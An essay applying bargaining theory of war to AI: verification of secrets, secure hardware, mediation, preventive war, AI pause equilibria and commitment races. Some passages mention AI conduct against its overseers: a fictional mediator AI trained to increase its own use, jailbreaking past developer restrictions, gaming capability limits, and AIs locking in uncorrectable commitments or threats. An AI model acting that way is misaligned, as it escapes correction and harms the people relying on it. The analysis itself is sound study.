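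Without proof, this deal would fail because a weak B would claim to be strong and get 0.7 instead of 0.3. Players in Forges's version cannot verify each other's secrets, so a deal has to leave nobody with a reason to lie. Fey and Ramsay's peaceful procedures have to meet the same condition, which is why some disputes have no such procedure. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop this condition. A weak B would still prefer the strong B's share, but A gives B 0.7 only if inspectors find that B is strong, so a false claim gets B nothing.

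The devices in the proof cooperate only with the exact partners they were designed for, much like Tennenholtz's program that cooperates with its copy. DiGiovanni and Clifton also construct a more flexible program. Like Oesterheld's design, it simulates the other programs and cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε, but here cooperating includes disclosing its secret. All the programs read the same random numbers, so they stop simulating together, even with more than two players. The design also prevents each program from detecting whether it is in a simulation or the real game, since a program that could tell the two apart could cooperate in the simulation and cheat in the real game. A player can still gain from cheating, but by at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1%.

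### Which parties could meet the conditions

DiGiovanni and Clifton call their framework an idealised standard that neither the AI systems nor the human institutions of 2023 could meet. It assumes that

- each party can prove its secret and cannot fake the proof
- each can read the others' commitments
- all of them start from the same probabilities
- they share a source of random numbers
- they expect to play the same equilibrium.

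Shared random numbers are the easiest to arrange, because the parties can use a natural source they all observe. A common prior is more doubtful, both for AIs with different training and for governments.

Governments can already prove some things to inspectors, but human inspectors will remember whatever else they saw. A treaty's text is public, but nobody can check what a government will do when the treaty becomes inconvenient.

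Secure hardware may help AI agents do better. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a computer chip that is meant to keep even the machine's owner from seeing or changing what a program does there. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose it for inventors who cannot sell an idea without revealing it. The buyer's and seller's AI agents examine the invention and bargain inside the hardware, which deletes everything if they do not agree on a price. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that people cannot verifiably forget and that ordinary software could keep a hidden copy, so the hardware has to make the deletion credible.

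In principle, the same method could help with the weak point. An AI inspector could examine B's forces inside the hardware and report only whether B is strong. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest a similar method for reading commitments. Two AIs would put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies could read each other's full code and report only what both sides' commitments allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents.

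The hardware is only as trustworthy as its makers. Stephenson and colleagues suppose that k makers would have to collude to steal a secret, that each has a probability p of exposing the theft, and that a maker caught stealing pays a penalty C. They calculate that the secret is safe only if it is worth no more than

k × C × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

With three makers and p at 20%, the limit is about 2.9 times the penalty. That may be enough for an invention, but a secret that could decide a war might be worth more than any penalty a company could pay, and a government might protect the company from the penalty.

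An AI agent also has to recognise when it is safe to reveal what it knows. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026), ten language models negotiated with a buyer on behalf of inventors. A judge model scored how much each one revealed, from 0 for nothing to 1 for everything. The secure hardware and its certificates were simulated.

| What the agent learned about its surroundings | Average disclosure |
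|---|---|
| They are not secure | 0.30 |
| They are secure, with no proof | 0.45 |
| They are secure, and the security check passed | 0.47 |
| They are secure, but the security check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models became more guarded after a failed check, but a passed check increased disclosure little on average because their reactions varied so much. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o and two other models revealed less than they had with no proof. Most of the increase in trust came from the bare claim of security, which a dishonest host could make as easily. Bottazzi and Park use disclosure as a stand-in for trust, so a model that stayed quiet for other reasons would seem to distrust the hardware. The models date from March 2026 or earlier, and newer ones may judge such evidence better.

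Verifying what a program is committed to do is probably harder than verifying which program a machine is running. A certificate from secure hardware can prove which program is running, but it doesn't show what the program will do. If the program is a neural network, its commitments may be encoded in billions of numbers, with no line of code that states them. DiGiovanni and Clifton doubt that AIs trained by different developers could understand each other's commitments unless the developers had worked together on this. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* mentions interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, as a possible help, but as of 2025 it described detecting AI deception as something of an open problem.

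Cryptography could in theory let agents reveal only what a deal requires. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), it is unclear how to apply such methods to agents that talk freely, since a listener can infer secrets from the context and history of a conversation.

Even parties that meet all the technical conditions have to agree on terms. Under the deal above, A averages 0.60, which is less than the 0.65 it earned by gambling on a low offer. A would rather promise 0.62 to a strong B and 0.22 to a weak one, because it would then average 0.68. Either kind of B would still get more than it did when A gambled. Both deals can be equilibria, and the theorem does not determine which one the parties will choose.

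### What a neutral mediator could add

Parties that cannot read each other might still trust a third party, and an AI mediator could be attractive if both sides could inspect it and make it forget what they told it. Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, find that a mediator with no power to enforce anything can be as effective as an arbitrator whose rulings are binding. The mediator hears each side in confidence and makes recommendations that do not reveal to a strong side that its opponent is weak.

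In the example where A and B are each equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong side expects 0.7 from war with a weak opponent and 0.4 from war with a strong one. If a mediator recommends a share of 0.6, a strong side will refuse if it knows its opponent is weak, but will accept if it thinks the opponent is equally likely to be strong or weak, because it then expects only 0.55 from war. The two sides cannot achieve this through direct talks because, as Hörner and colleagues point out, those are not confidential.

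But a side can still lie in a confidential report. In the same example, a mediator that cannot verify what it hears has to let some wars happen. The best it can do is have two weak sides split evenly, give a strong side 0.7 against a weak one, and let two strong sides fight. A weak side that tells the truth then averages 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.4. If it claims to be strong, it gets 0.7 from a weak opponent but a war worth 0.1 against a strong one, which also averages 0.4. If two strong sides fought any less often, weak sides would start to lie. War therefore happens a quarter of the time, whereas a mediator that could check both sides' strength could prevent it entirely.

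Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved the best-known limit of this kind in 1983, for a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for a good. According to the summary in *Truthful Bilateral Trade is Impossible even with Fixed Prices* (Segal-Halevi and Hassidim, 2017), no procedure can meet four conditions at once: both sides take part willingly, neither gains by lying, nobody adds outside money, and the good changes hands whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does.

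The theorem concerns values that can fall anywhere in a range, but a simpler case shows the problem. Suppose a good is worth either $0 or $8 to the seller and either $2 or $10 to the buyer, with even odds in each case. They should trade unless the seller's value is $8 and the buyer's is $2. If a $0 seller claims that her value is $8, she sells only to a $10 buyer, but for at least $8, so she gains at least $4 on average by lying. She must therefore gain at least $4 on average by being honest. By the same reasoning, so must a $10 buyer. Half of all sellers and half of all buyers are of these types, so honesty requires a combined gain of at least $2 + $2 = $4 per meeting. But trade creates $10, $2, $2 or nothing, depending on the pair, for an average of $3.50, which is at least 50 cents too little.

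A more intelligent mediator would face the same shortfall. An outsider could cover it, or the parties could prove their values, which would remove the need to pay them for honesty. The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* notes that the result also depends on how information is distributed. If each side's private information is evidence about the other's, a mediator can check one report against the other and may be able to do better. Rival states often spy on each other, so this exception could matter for them.

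Good mediation might also encourage states to arm. In *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization*, Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues (2019) point out that this may happen because institutions that keep disputes from turning into wars also make it less risky to start a dispute.

An AI mediator might not stay neutral, either. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) tells a fictional story in which governments negotiate treaties with software that its developers trained to increase its own use. The software settles many small disputes and produces ever more complicated agreements, until governments cannot manage foreign affairs without it and wars become more frequent. Critch and Russell also describe a problem that even a well-meaning mediator would face. When two parties hold different beliefs, the mediator can often close a deal by including what amounts to a bet. If A is sure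 its new missile defence works and B is sure it doesn't, each will gladly accept terms that depend on a test. Both expect to gain, but the mediator may already know which of them is wrong.

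## Whether parties can bind themselves when power is shifting

Proof and mediation help when one side lacks information. Suppose A and B know each other's strength, costs and aims, and agree about how these will change. They may still go to war if A is about to become much stronger. Peace would require A to promise not to use its new strength, but B can see that A will have every reason to use it.

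### Preventive war

Fearon models preventive war by repeating the basic bargaining game indefinitely. In each period A demands a share of the prize, and B either accepts for that period or goes to war. Whoever wins a war takes the whole prize from then on. A's chance of winning is p1 in the first period and rises to p2 in every later period. A benefit one period away is worth δ times as much as the same benefit now, with δ between 0 and 1. With the prize worth 1 per period, holding all of it forever is worth 1 + δ + δ² + ... = 1 / (1 − δ).

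If B fights at once, it expects

(1 − p1) / (1 − δ) − cB.

If B waits, A will demand p2 + cB(1 − δ) in every later period, because that is the most B would accept at the new odds. A can soften this only by giving B a good first period, and the best it can give is the whole prize. Peace is therefore worth at most

1 + δ × (1 − p2 − cB(1 − δ)) / (1 − δ)

to B. B attacks if war is worth more than this. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ and cancelling terms gives the condition

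δp2 − p1 > cB(1 − δ)².

Suppose the discount factor δ is 0.9, A's chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 to 0.7, and fighting would lose B 2, where 1 is the value of the whole prize for one period. War now is worth 0.7 / 0.1 − 2 = 5 to B. After the shift, A will demand 0.7 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.9 of the prize each period, which leaves B 0.1. Even if A gives B the whole prize in the first period, peace is worth only 1 + 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 1.9 to B, so B attacks.

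Both sides would prefer a permanent division to war. If A took 0.4 in every period, B would get 6 in total and A would get 4, which is more than the 3 − cA that A can expect from war. But in the second period A could raise its demand to 0.9, and B would do no better by fighting. A may know that its future demand is about to cause a war it doesn't want. B forecasts A's behaviour correctly, and a more intelligent B would make the same forecast.

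A small shift does not lead B to attack. If A's chance of winning rises only from 0.30 to 0.33, A will later demand 0.53, and the later periods are worth 9 × 0.47 = 4.23 to B. A can then match what B would get by attacking if it gives B 0.77 of the prize in the first period. With these numbers, B attacks only if A's later chance of winning, p2, is above about 0.36.

A binding commitment by B, like one by A, could prevent this war. Suppose war would also cost A 2, and B could bind itself to fight in the second period unless it got half the prize. A would then expect 0.7 / 0.1 − 2 = 5 from war, no more than from half the prize in every period, so it would settle. Peace would be worth up to 5.5 to B, so B would have no reason to attack early. Without a binding commitment, A would have no reason to believe the threat, because in the second period B would rather accept a demand for 0.8 of the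 prize than fight.

Fearon stresses that B fears the peace it will have to accept later, not necessarily a future attack. After conquering Kuwait, or even Saudi Arabia, Iraq would not have invaded the United States, but it could have used its control of oil to extract concessions. In 1914, German leaders similarly worried that a stronger Russia could press its interests in the Balkans without attacking anyone, and that Austria-Hungary would have to give way. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but the fear made them more willing to risk war.

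The formula applies only while A's later demand is at or below 1, the whole prize. Beyond that point, a destructive enough war can deter even a side that expects to lose everything later. If war would cost B 6.5, for example, A could take the whole prize from the second period on, and the formula would still predict an attack. But B would expect only 0.5 from war, so it would accept a good share in the first period and nothing afterward.

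Nuclear weapons may put rival AI powers in this position. That would fit the findings of Burdette and Demelash, who judged in their 2025 work for RAND that the absolute probability of preventive attack is low. *Demonstrating Restraint* places their work at the low end of the range of opinion and *Superintelligence Strategy* at the high end. Much of the disagreement is about how large the shift in power would be and how destructive the war would be, which are both inputs to the model.

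### The advantage of striking first

Two gunslingers may both prefer living in peace to a gunfight, yet each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do so. Repeated dealings would not help, because the victim may not be alive to retaliate.

Fearon uses this example to introduce preemptive war. Let pf be A's chance of winning if A attacks first, and ps its chance if B does. The costs are again shares of a single prize, as in the basic model. A prefers a share x to attacking only if x > pf − cA, and B prefers the deal to attacking only if x < ps + cB. No deal satisfies both when

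pf − ps > cA + cB.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, and each loses 0.1 by fighting. A would win 70% of the time by striking first and 40% of the time if B struck first. A therefore expects 0.6 from a surprise attack and B expects 0.5 from one of its own, so no split of the prize can give both sides as much as they expect from attacking first. If both attacked at once and A won 55% of the time, war would be worth 0.45 to A and 0.35 to B. Both would prefer a 55–45 split to that war, but either could do better by agreeing to the split and then attacking while the other side kept to it.

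An offensive advantage does not always have this effect. If attacking only takes fewer resources than defending, the range of deals shrinks but some remain. If new weapons make total victory and total defeat both more likely, states that care mostly about survival may find war less attractive.

Fearon knows of no war explained by the extreme case, in which one side would always want to attack however the disputes were settled. Even the leaders of July 1914, who exaggerated the value of striking first, did not argue that they were in this position, and they had lived in peace with the same weapons the month before. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other causes of war worse by leaving fewer acceptable deals. AI could leave fewer still if it made surprise cyberattacks more effective, or more if it made forces harder to find and disable.

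### Why fast shifts are dangerous

Powell traces both preventive and preemptive war to large, rapid shifts in power. The shift comes from one side's growth in a preventive war and from the decision to talk in a preemptive one, since a side that talks instead of striking first gives its rival the chance to do so.

Powell's general condition compares the size of the shift with what the two sides save by not fighting. Let MA and MB be what each can secure by fighting now, MA′ what A can secure by fighting next period, and V the value of everything there is to divide. Bargaining must break down at some point if

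δMA′ − MA > V − (MA + MB).

If war destroys a fraction d of the prize and both sides are very patient, this becomes

(rise in A's chance of winning) × (1 − d) > d.

When war destroys 20% of the prize, a rise in one side's chance of winning has to exceed 25 percentage points to cause war. A sudden jump from 30% to 70% does so, but the same rise spread over ten periods is only 4 points per period and need not cause war. This is why it matters so much whether an AI-driven shift in power would take weeks or years.

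The threshold is higher than in Fearon's example partly because Powell lets the declining side make the offers. That side therefore keeps everything saved by avoiding war, so it can accept a larger loss of power before it prefers to fight. In Fearon's example, the rising side makes the offers and keeps the savings.

Concessions can also shift power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have wanted for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell describes Fearon's result that if each small concession changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, the weaker side keeps giving ground and never fights. In his model, war requires a concession that changes those odds sharply, such as a mountain pass that decides who can invade.

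Shifts in power within a country can have the same effect. Suppose a ruling faction gets 80% of the country's wealth while in power and 20% if it loses power. It has an even chance of staying in power after a peace deal and a 90% chance after a victory. The country would win a war 60% of the time, and war would destroy 10% of the prize. The country as a whole would prefer any share above 0.54 to war, and its opponent would concede up to 0.64. But the faction expects 0.6 × 0.9 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2) ≈ 0.40 from fighting and only half of the country's share from a settlement, so it demands a share of about 0.80, more than the opponent would accept. The faction's domestic rivals would gain by promising it a larger share of the wealth after a settlement, if it could believe them.

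When power is constant, the lack of an enforcer may matter surprisingly little. *Credibility and Commitment in Crisis Bargaining* (Fey, Meirowitz and Ramsay, 2013) models bargaining in which A can withdraw a demand after B accepts it and ask for more. In the earlier example, A demanded 0.9 and would learn from B's acceptance that B's cost of war is 0.4. But 0.9 is the most that such a B would accept, so A has no reason to reopen the deal. This result applies to secrets about costs, but a government that learns its opponent is weak may well want to go back on its word, as in Fearon and Jin's model of civil war.

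### Britain in 1939

Powell argues that explanations based only on private information are wrong about some wars. In the usual models, two sides that know everything about each other always settle. B would rather concede whatever it takes to satisfy A than fight, because B keeps what fighting would have destroyed. War should therefore become less likely as the two sides learn about each other.

Britain's experience before the Second World War was the opposite. After Germany annexed Austria, Alexander Cadogan, the senior official at the Foreign Office, thought Hitler might expand eastwards but was not certain. Britain and France made larger and larger concessions in the hope of finding out what would satisfy him. By the time Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, British leaders were much surer of his aims and much less willing to accept them. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary,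 Lord Halifax, wrote of Hitler's ambitions in the East that he could not "see any way of accommodating him."

Germany was arguably the side that lacked information, but Powell thinks its uncertainty affected only the timing of the war. Hitler ordered an attack on Poland for 26 August 1939 and cancelled it within four hours, after learning that Britain had ratified its alliance with Poland and that Italy was not ready to fight. He told Hermann Göring that the delay was temporary, to see whether he could keep Britain out. Powell accepts that Hitler would probably not have provoked the crisis in the spring of 1939 had he known Britain would stand firm. But in the summer of 1940, Hitler launched an air offensive and planned an invasion because Britain would not give in.

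That evidence is not conclusive, since by then Germany had already defeated France and a war with Britain looked much less damaging. Powell acknowledges that he is judging a counterfactual. Still, Britain's behaviour is hard to explain as a failure to learn, because the war might have started sooner if Britain had had better intelligence about Hitler in 1938.

Powell also objects that private information does not explain long wars well. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years, by which time the fighters usually knew each other's tactics and resolve well. The objection is weaker than it was in 2006, because Fearon and Jin have since shown that even a little private information about strength can prolong a war considerably.

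### Binding a future self

*Demonstrating Restraint* examines what the United States could do if rivals feared that powerful AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage. The rivals' uncertainty about US intentions adds to the commitment problem. A restrained United States has to show that it is restrained, while an aggressive one has to change its own incentives. The paper compares four kinds of cost that the United States could take on.

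| Kind of cost | When A pays it | Can it reassure B? |
|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever A does later | No |
| Installment | Later, whatever A does | No |
| Tying hands | Later, only if A breaks its promise | Yes, if large enough |
| Reducible | Now, with repayment if A keeps its promise | Yes, if large enough |

Suppose A would lose 3 in a preventive war, and domination would be worth 10 to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. A restrained A would give up as much as 3 to avoid the war. An aggressive A would give up as much as 13, because avoiding the war would also let it dominate later. An aggressive A would therefore make any sacrifice that a restrained A would make. Sacrifices can reveal a state's resolve in ordinary crises, but they can't reveal restraint here, because an aggressive state gains more from looking harmless.

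If the penalty for breaking the promise is at least 10, even an aggressive A will keep its word, so B does not need to know which kind of A it faces. But a penalty that large is hard to find. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a dominant state could ignore penalties from abroad. A financial penalty that would be huge today might also be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made vastly richer.

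One proposal for a reducible cost is to keep many of A's AI chips in another country. A could use them remotely, but the host could seize or destroy them if A attacked anyone. Unlike a deposit of money, the chips could stay there indefinitely, so A could not wait for their return and then attack. A might try to take them back by force, but it would have to strike the host and its intended victim at the same time.

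More speculative proposals would build restraints into military hardware. A weapon might fire only after an enemy attack, or shut down if it crossed into a rival's airspace. A detector might cut the power to A's military data centres if A struck first. Each side would have reason to fool the sensors, and B would have to be sure that A was not building other weapons without these restraints.

Intentions can also change, either because new leaders take office or because the prospect of overwhelming power changes what current leaders want. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests giving Congress more say over first strikes and covert operations, appointing officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty, and keeping up regular diplomacy, though none of these would be enough alone.

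A may not have to bind itself completely to keep B from attacking. In the paper's model, B attacks if the probability that A will subjugate it, multiplied by the harm that would do, exceeds the harm from a preventive war. Suppose subjugation would be five times as bad for B as the war, so B attacks if it puts the risk of subjugation above 20%. B thinks there is a 60% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 70% chance that A would then get it, and a 60% chance that A would then abuse it. That makes the risk about 25%, so B attacks. If A's efforts to bind itself reduce the last figure to 45%, the risk falls to about 19% and B holds back. B may also need reassurance for only a few years if it expects to catch up.

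### AI systems that refuse to subjugate

A could go further and give up the means to dominate. If all its powerful AI systems reliably refused to help subjugate another country, a later government could not use them to do so. *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that developers write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, the documents that describe how they intend an AI to behave. This would be a modest signal even if the AI sometimes failed to comply, but it would have to meet much harder conditions to serve as a guarantee.

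Users can still get AI systems to do things their developers tried to prevent, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply train its refusals away. B would therefore need evidence about the systems A is running now, not just about how A first trained them. B would also need to know that A had no secret systems, which might require tracking large amounts of computing power across A's territory. Chips that enforce limits on what they run might help, but developing them could take several years.

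Even a system that always refused to plan an attack might do research that people could turn into a weapon. Blocking all such research would mean giving up much of the benefit of powerful AI.

The guarantee must also hold after better AI is built. One solution is for each system to refuse to help build a successor unless the successor has the same restriction. But developers want to be able to correct an AI whose goals turn out to be wrong, and a restriction that nobody can remove limits that ability. The same technique could lock in bad principles as easily as good ones. If the rising party were an AI, it would have a similar problem vouching for its successors.

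### Limits on capability

A rising party can also limit its rise. If A in Fearon's example could hold its later chance of winning to 35% instead of 70%, B would not attack, and A could expect 5 in total instead of the 3 − cA it would get from war. Fearon sees this logic in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was supposed to let its rivals make gains too.

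A limit on growth in power is easier to enforce than a promise about how to use it. B can do nothing if A breaks a promise of good behaviour after becoming dominant, but B is still strong enough to respond if it catches A exceeding a limit while A is still growing. This works only if B can tell how powerful A has become.

AI companies have begun to discuss such limits, though mainly to keep people in control of AI rather than to prevent wars between states. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want AI labs to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability.

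In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes perplexity as the yardstick. It measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. A perplexity of 10 means that predicting the next piece of text is, on average, as uncertain as choosing among ten equally likely options. More capable models generally have lower perplexity. Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands.

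Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026), which published Anthropic's figures in return and offered to work on shared measures. Kaplan calls the measure an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the later reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same results on the first stage but capability scores of 127 and 149. Anthropic's concern, as Lorica summarises it, is that a limit on the first stage would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems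 of its own. Companies could also use the time to find better training methods.

In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) object that developers could game the measure. For instance, a developer could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit, but it could still be extremely capable. Larsen et al. still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could be part of a wider scheme. Pachocki himself concedes that comparing perplexity across companies is difficult.

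A limit on inputs might be harder to evade. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies disclose how they use their computing power, have independent auditors check the disclosures, and cap the share they use to make AI more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. In the longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that the basic audit would not withstand determined cheating, but extra measures could keep the error to about 6%.

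Any of these schemes, if applied to states, would make the shift in power slower or easier to see. A measure that A can manipulate does neither, and it might do harm if B relied on it until it was too late.

### When a pause would enforce itself

No one would have to enforce a limit if each side preferred to stop as long as the other did. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, work out when this would hold for a moratorium on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. A safe victory is worth 1 and, if the winner takes everything, a safe defeat is worth 0. If the winner loses control of the AI, both states get −C. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control, and a winner that paused to put safety first has none.

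Suppose the two are evenly matched and it is fairly clear what developing superintelligence requires. If both pause, each has an even chance of winning safely, worth 0.5. A state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82% of the time, so it expects

0.82 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

This is less than 0.5 when C is above about 1.6. A mutual pause is then stable, because neither side gains by breaking it. But if the other side is racing, pausing leaves only an 18% chance of winning and is worthwhile only when C is above about 8.9. When C is between these two values, both a mutual pause and a mutual race are stable, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do.

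The paper's formulas give the following thresholds for evenly matched states. The middle row is for greater uncertainty about what superintelligence requires, and the last is for a safe defeat worth 0.3.

| Situation | C above which a mutual pause is stable | C above which each side pauses even if the other races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
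| Loser keeps some benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |

An unequal race is harder to stop than an even one. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both sides follow the same policy, then at C = 2 it pauses whatever its rival does. The laggard still races, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to catch up. The laggard will pause too only if C is above about 3.6.

Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see loss of control as a serious danger, citing expert warnings, opinion polls and the safety institutes that several countries founded from 2023 onwards. This evidence shows concern, but it does not show that any government considers catastrophe so much worse than defeat. The model also assumes that each side knows C and can see what the other is doing, and that neither can attack.

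Progress in AI safety could weaken the case for stopping. If racing carried a 5% risk of catastrophe instead of 15%, a mutual pause between evenly matched states would be stable only if C were above about 2.9. Better analysis of the danger could therefore move governments towards a moratorium or away from one, depending on how high the risk turned out to be.

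## Whether stronger commitments bring peace or clashing demands

A greater ability to make binding commitments should make commitment problems rarer. But Clifton warns that it could also make incompatible commitments more likely, because agents sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. For example, a state that could bind its future governments to respect its neighbours could also bind them to reject any settlement that gave it less than 70% of a disputed prize.

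### How two firm sides end up fighting

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each can either bind itself to stand firm or yield. The table shows what each gets, with A's result first.

| | B is firm | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A is firm** | 0.2, 0.2 (war) | 0.7, 0.3 |
| **A yields** | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.5, 0.5 |

If A sees that B has already bound itself to be firm, A should yield, because 0.3 is better than 0.2. Each side would therefore like to commit first and let the other see it. If neither can see the other's choice in time, each has to guess. Let q be the probability, in one side's estimate, that the other will yield. Then

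- being firm is worth 0.7q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.5q
- yielding is worth 0.5q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.2q.

Being firm is better whenever q, the probability that the other side yields, is above one third. If each side thinks the other has an even chance of yielding, both commit to being firm, and they fight. If neither could bind itself, either side could still back down after finding that the other was firm, and would gain 0.1 by doing so.

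Two sides with accurate beliefs can still end up fighting. In one equilibrium of the game, each side chooses at random and is firm two thirds of the time. Both are firm, and so they fight, four ninths of the time, and each side's average payoff is about 0.37. The game also has two peaceful equilibria, in which one side is firm and the other yields, but A and B prefer different ones.

Two sides could try to avoid clashing demands by binding themselves to an equal split. But if each thinks the other is 80% likely to yield, each values being firm at 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6, and no split gives both 0.6. Two governments that both expect to win a war have the same problem. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds that each side may exaggerate its confidence to get a better deal.

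### Commitment races

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argues that the advantage of committing first could push agents into committing too soon. The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent will threaten anyone it expects to give in, and it will give in to a credible threat when resisting would be worse. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel forces the other to swerve, but if both do this at once, they crash.

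The race to commit depends on how much an agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, and not necessarily on clock time. An AI that works out its rival's demand before settling on its own is like a driver in a game of chicken who has just seen the other's steering wheel fly out. Agents therefore have a reason to commit before they have learned or thought very much. Kokotajlo imagines two AGIs that each bind themselves early on to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet many years later and go to war. Their intelligence does not help, because they made the commitments before they had thought the matter through.

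Threats seldom end in disaster among people today, partly because bullies get a bad reputation. Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a devastating commitment just by changing its code, and that its reputation might matter less when the stakes are very high. He does not claim that war is the likely outcome.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that a sensible agent would not reward early commitments. In the $100 example, where a fight is worth $30 to each person, suppose A thinks $50 is fair. If B commits to demanding $60, A can accept with a probability just under two thirds. B then expects slightly less than ⅔ × $60 + ⅓ × $30 = $50, so B gains nothing by demanding more than $50, however early B commits. A can accept smaller demands more often. If B sincerely believes that $55 is fair, A can accept almost 80% of the time, though they still fight the rest of the time. Kokotajlo agreed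 that truly rational agents would probably manage something like this, but was not confident that the AGIs people build would. Dai was less sure that a good general solution exists even in theory.

The LessWrong post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* proposed that a superintelligence could resist a rival's influence by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025 the post's author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument, but still hoped to prevent a small overlap between two demands from causing a disaster.

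One way to limit the damage from clashing demands is to scale the punishment to how much the demands overlap. Suppose two AIs each claim 51% of a prize. Each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus another half point for every point its own final share falls below 51%. Both end up with 47%, so together they lose only 6% of the prize. Without the extra penalty, an AI could claim 70% at no risk, since it would keep 49% even if the other objected.

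### Why an agent may choose not to look

In *Taboo “equilibrium”* (2026), DiGiovanni asks why two AIs would make incompatible demands if they could verify each other's commitments and private information posed no problem. In the first of the two phases in DiGiovanni's model of AI bargaining, each AI chooses the program that will bargain for it. It can commit to a program at once or make a partial commitment, such as never accepting less than half or leaving later decisions to a successor that follows certain principles. It can also spend time preparing, and open or close channels for learning about the other's commitments.

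The second phase begins once each AI knows which program the other has committed to. The programs state their demands and what they will do if the talks fail. If the demands are compatible, the AIs divide the prize accordingly. If not, each does what it said it would do, which may mean war.

B may prefer not to read A's program before choosing its own, even if reading it could prevent a clash. A can write a program that demands more from any rival that looked first, since such a rival is probably willing to adjust. In the example above, B gets 0.3 if it looks and then yields to a firm A. If B commits to being firm without looking, it expects 0.2 + 0.5q, where q is the probability it assigns to A yielding. This is more than 0.3 when q is over 20%.

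B could also commit, without first looking at A's program, to a program that lowers its demand if the two demands clash. But A has the same incentive to exploit this, by demanding more from programs that back down. Two very similar AIs might make the same choice, so each could make a moderate demand and expect the other to do the same. DiGiovanni doubts this would always work, because two AIs can share a theory of rational choice and still see the situation differently.

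A side can also close a channel to defend itself. A may want to use a sophisticated program that it cannot yet credibly commit to. Until it can, B has a reason to lock in a high demand, but only if B expects A to find out and adjust. By closing the channel, A can show B that the demand would have no effect. If B does the same, however, neither will learn of a clash in time to avoid it.

DiGiovanni does not assume that the AIs will reach an equilibrium, because they would generally need accurate beliefs about each other's strategies, and each may have an incentive not to get them. They could study each other's past behaviour, but it may be a poor guide if earlier disputes had lower stakes or a court to settle them. An AI could also try to predict its rival by considering what it would do in the rival's place, but this works only if the two reason very similarly.

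Even programs that read each other's code can clash. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) gives the example of two AI assistants arranging a meeting. Each side's favourite time is worth 3 to it and 1 to the other, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. A side can submit a program that insists on its favourite time unless the other program is certain to insist on its own. If each side expects the other to submit this program, each does best to submit one that always insists, so both insist and no meeting takes place.

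None of this shows that war is likely. DiGiovanni rejects the idea that clashes are inevitable, and a model that allows such a wide range of beliefs cannot predict how often clashes would happen.

### Making a clash less destructive

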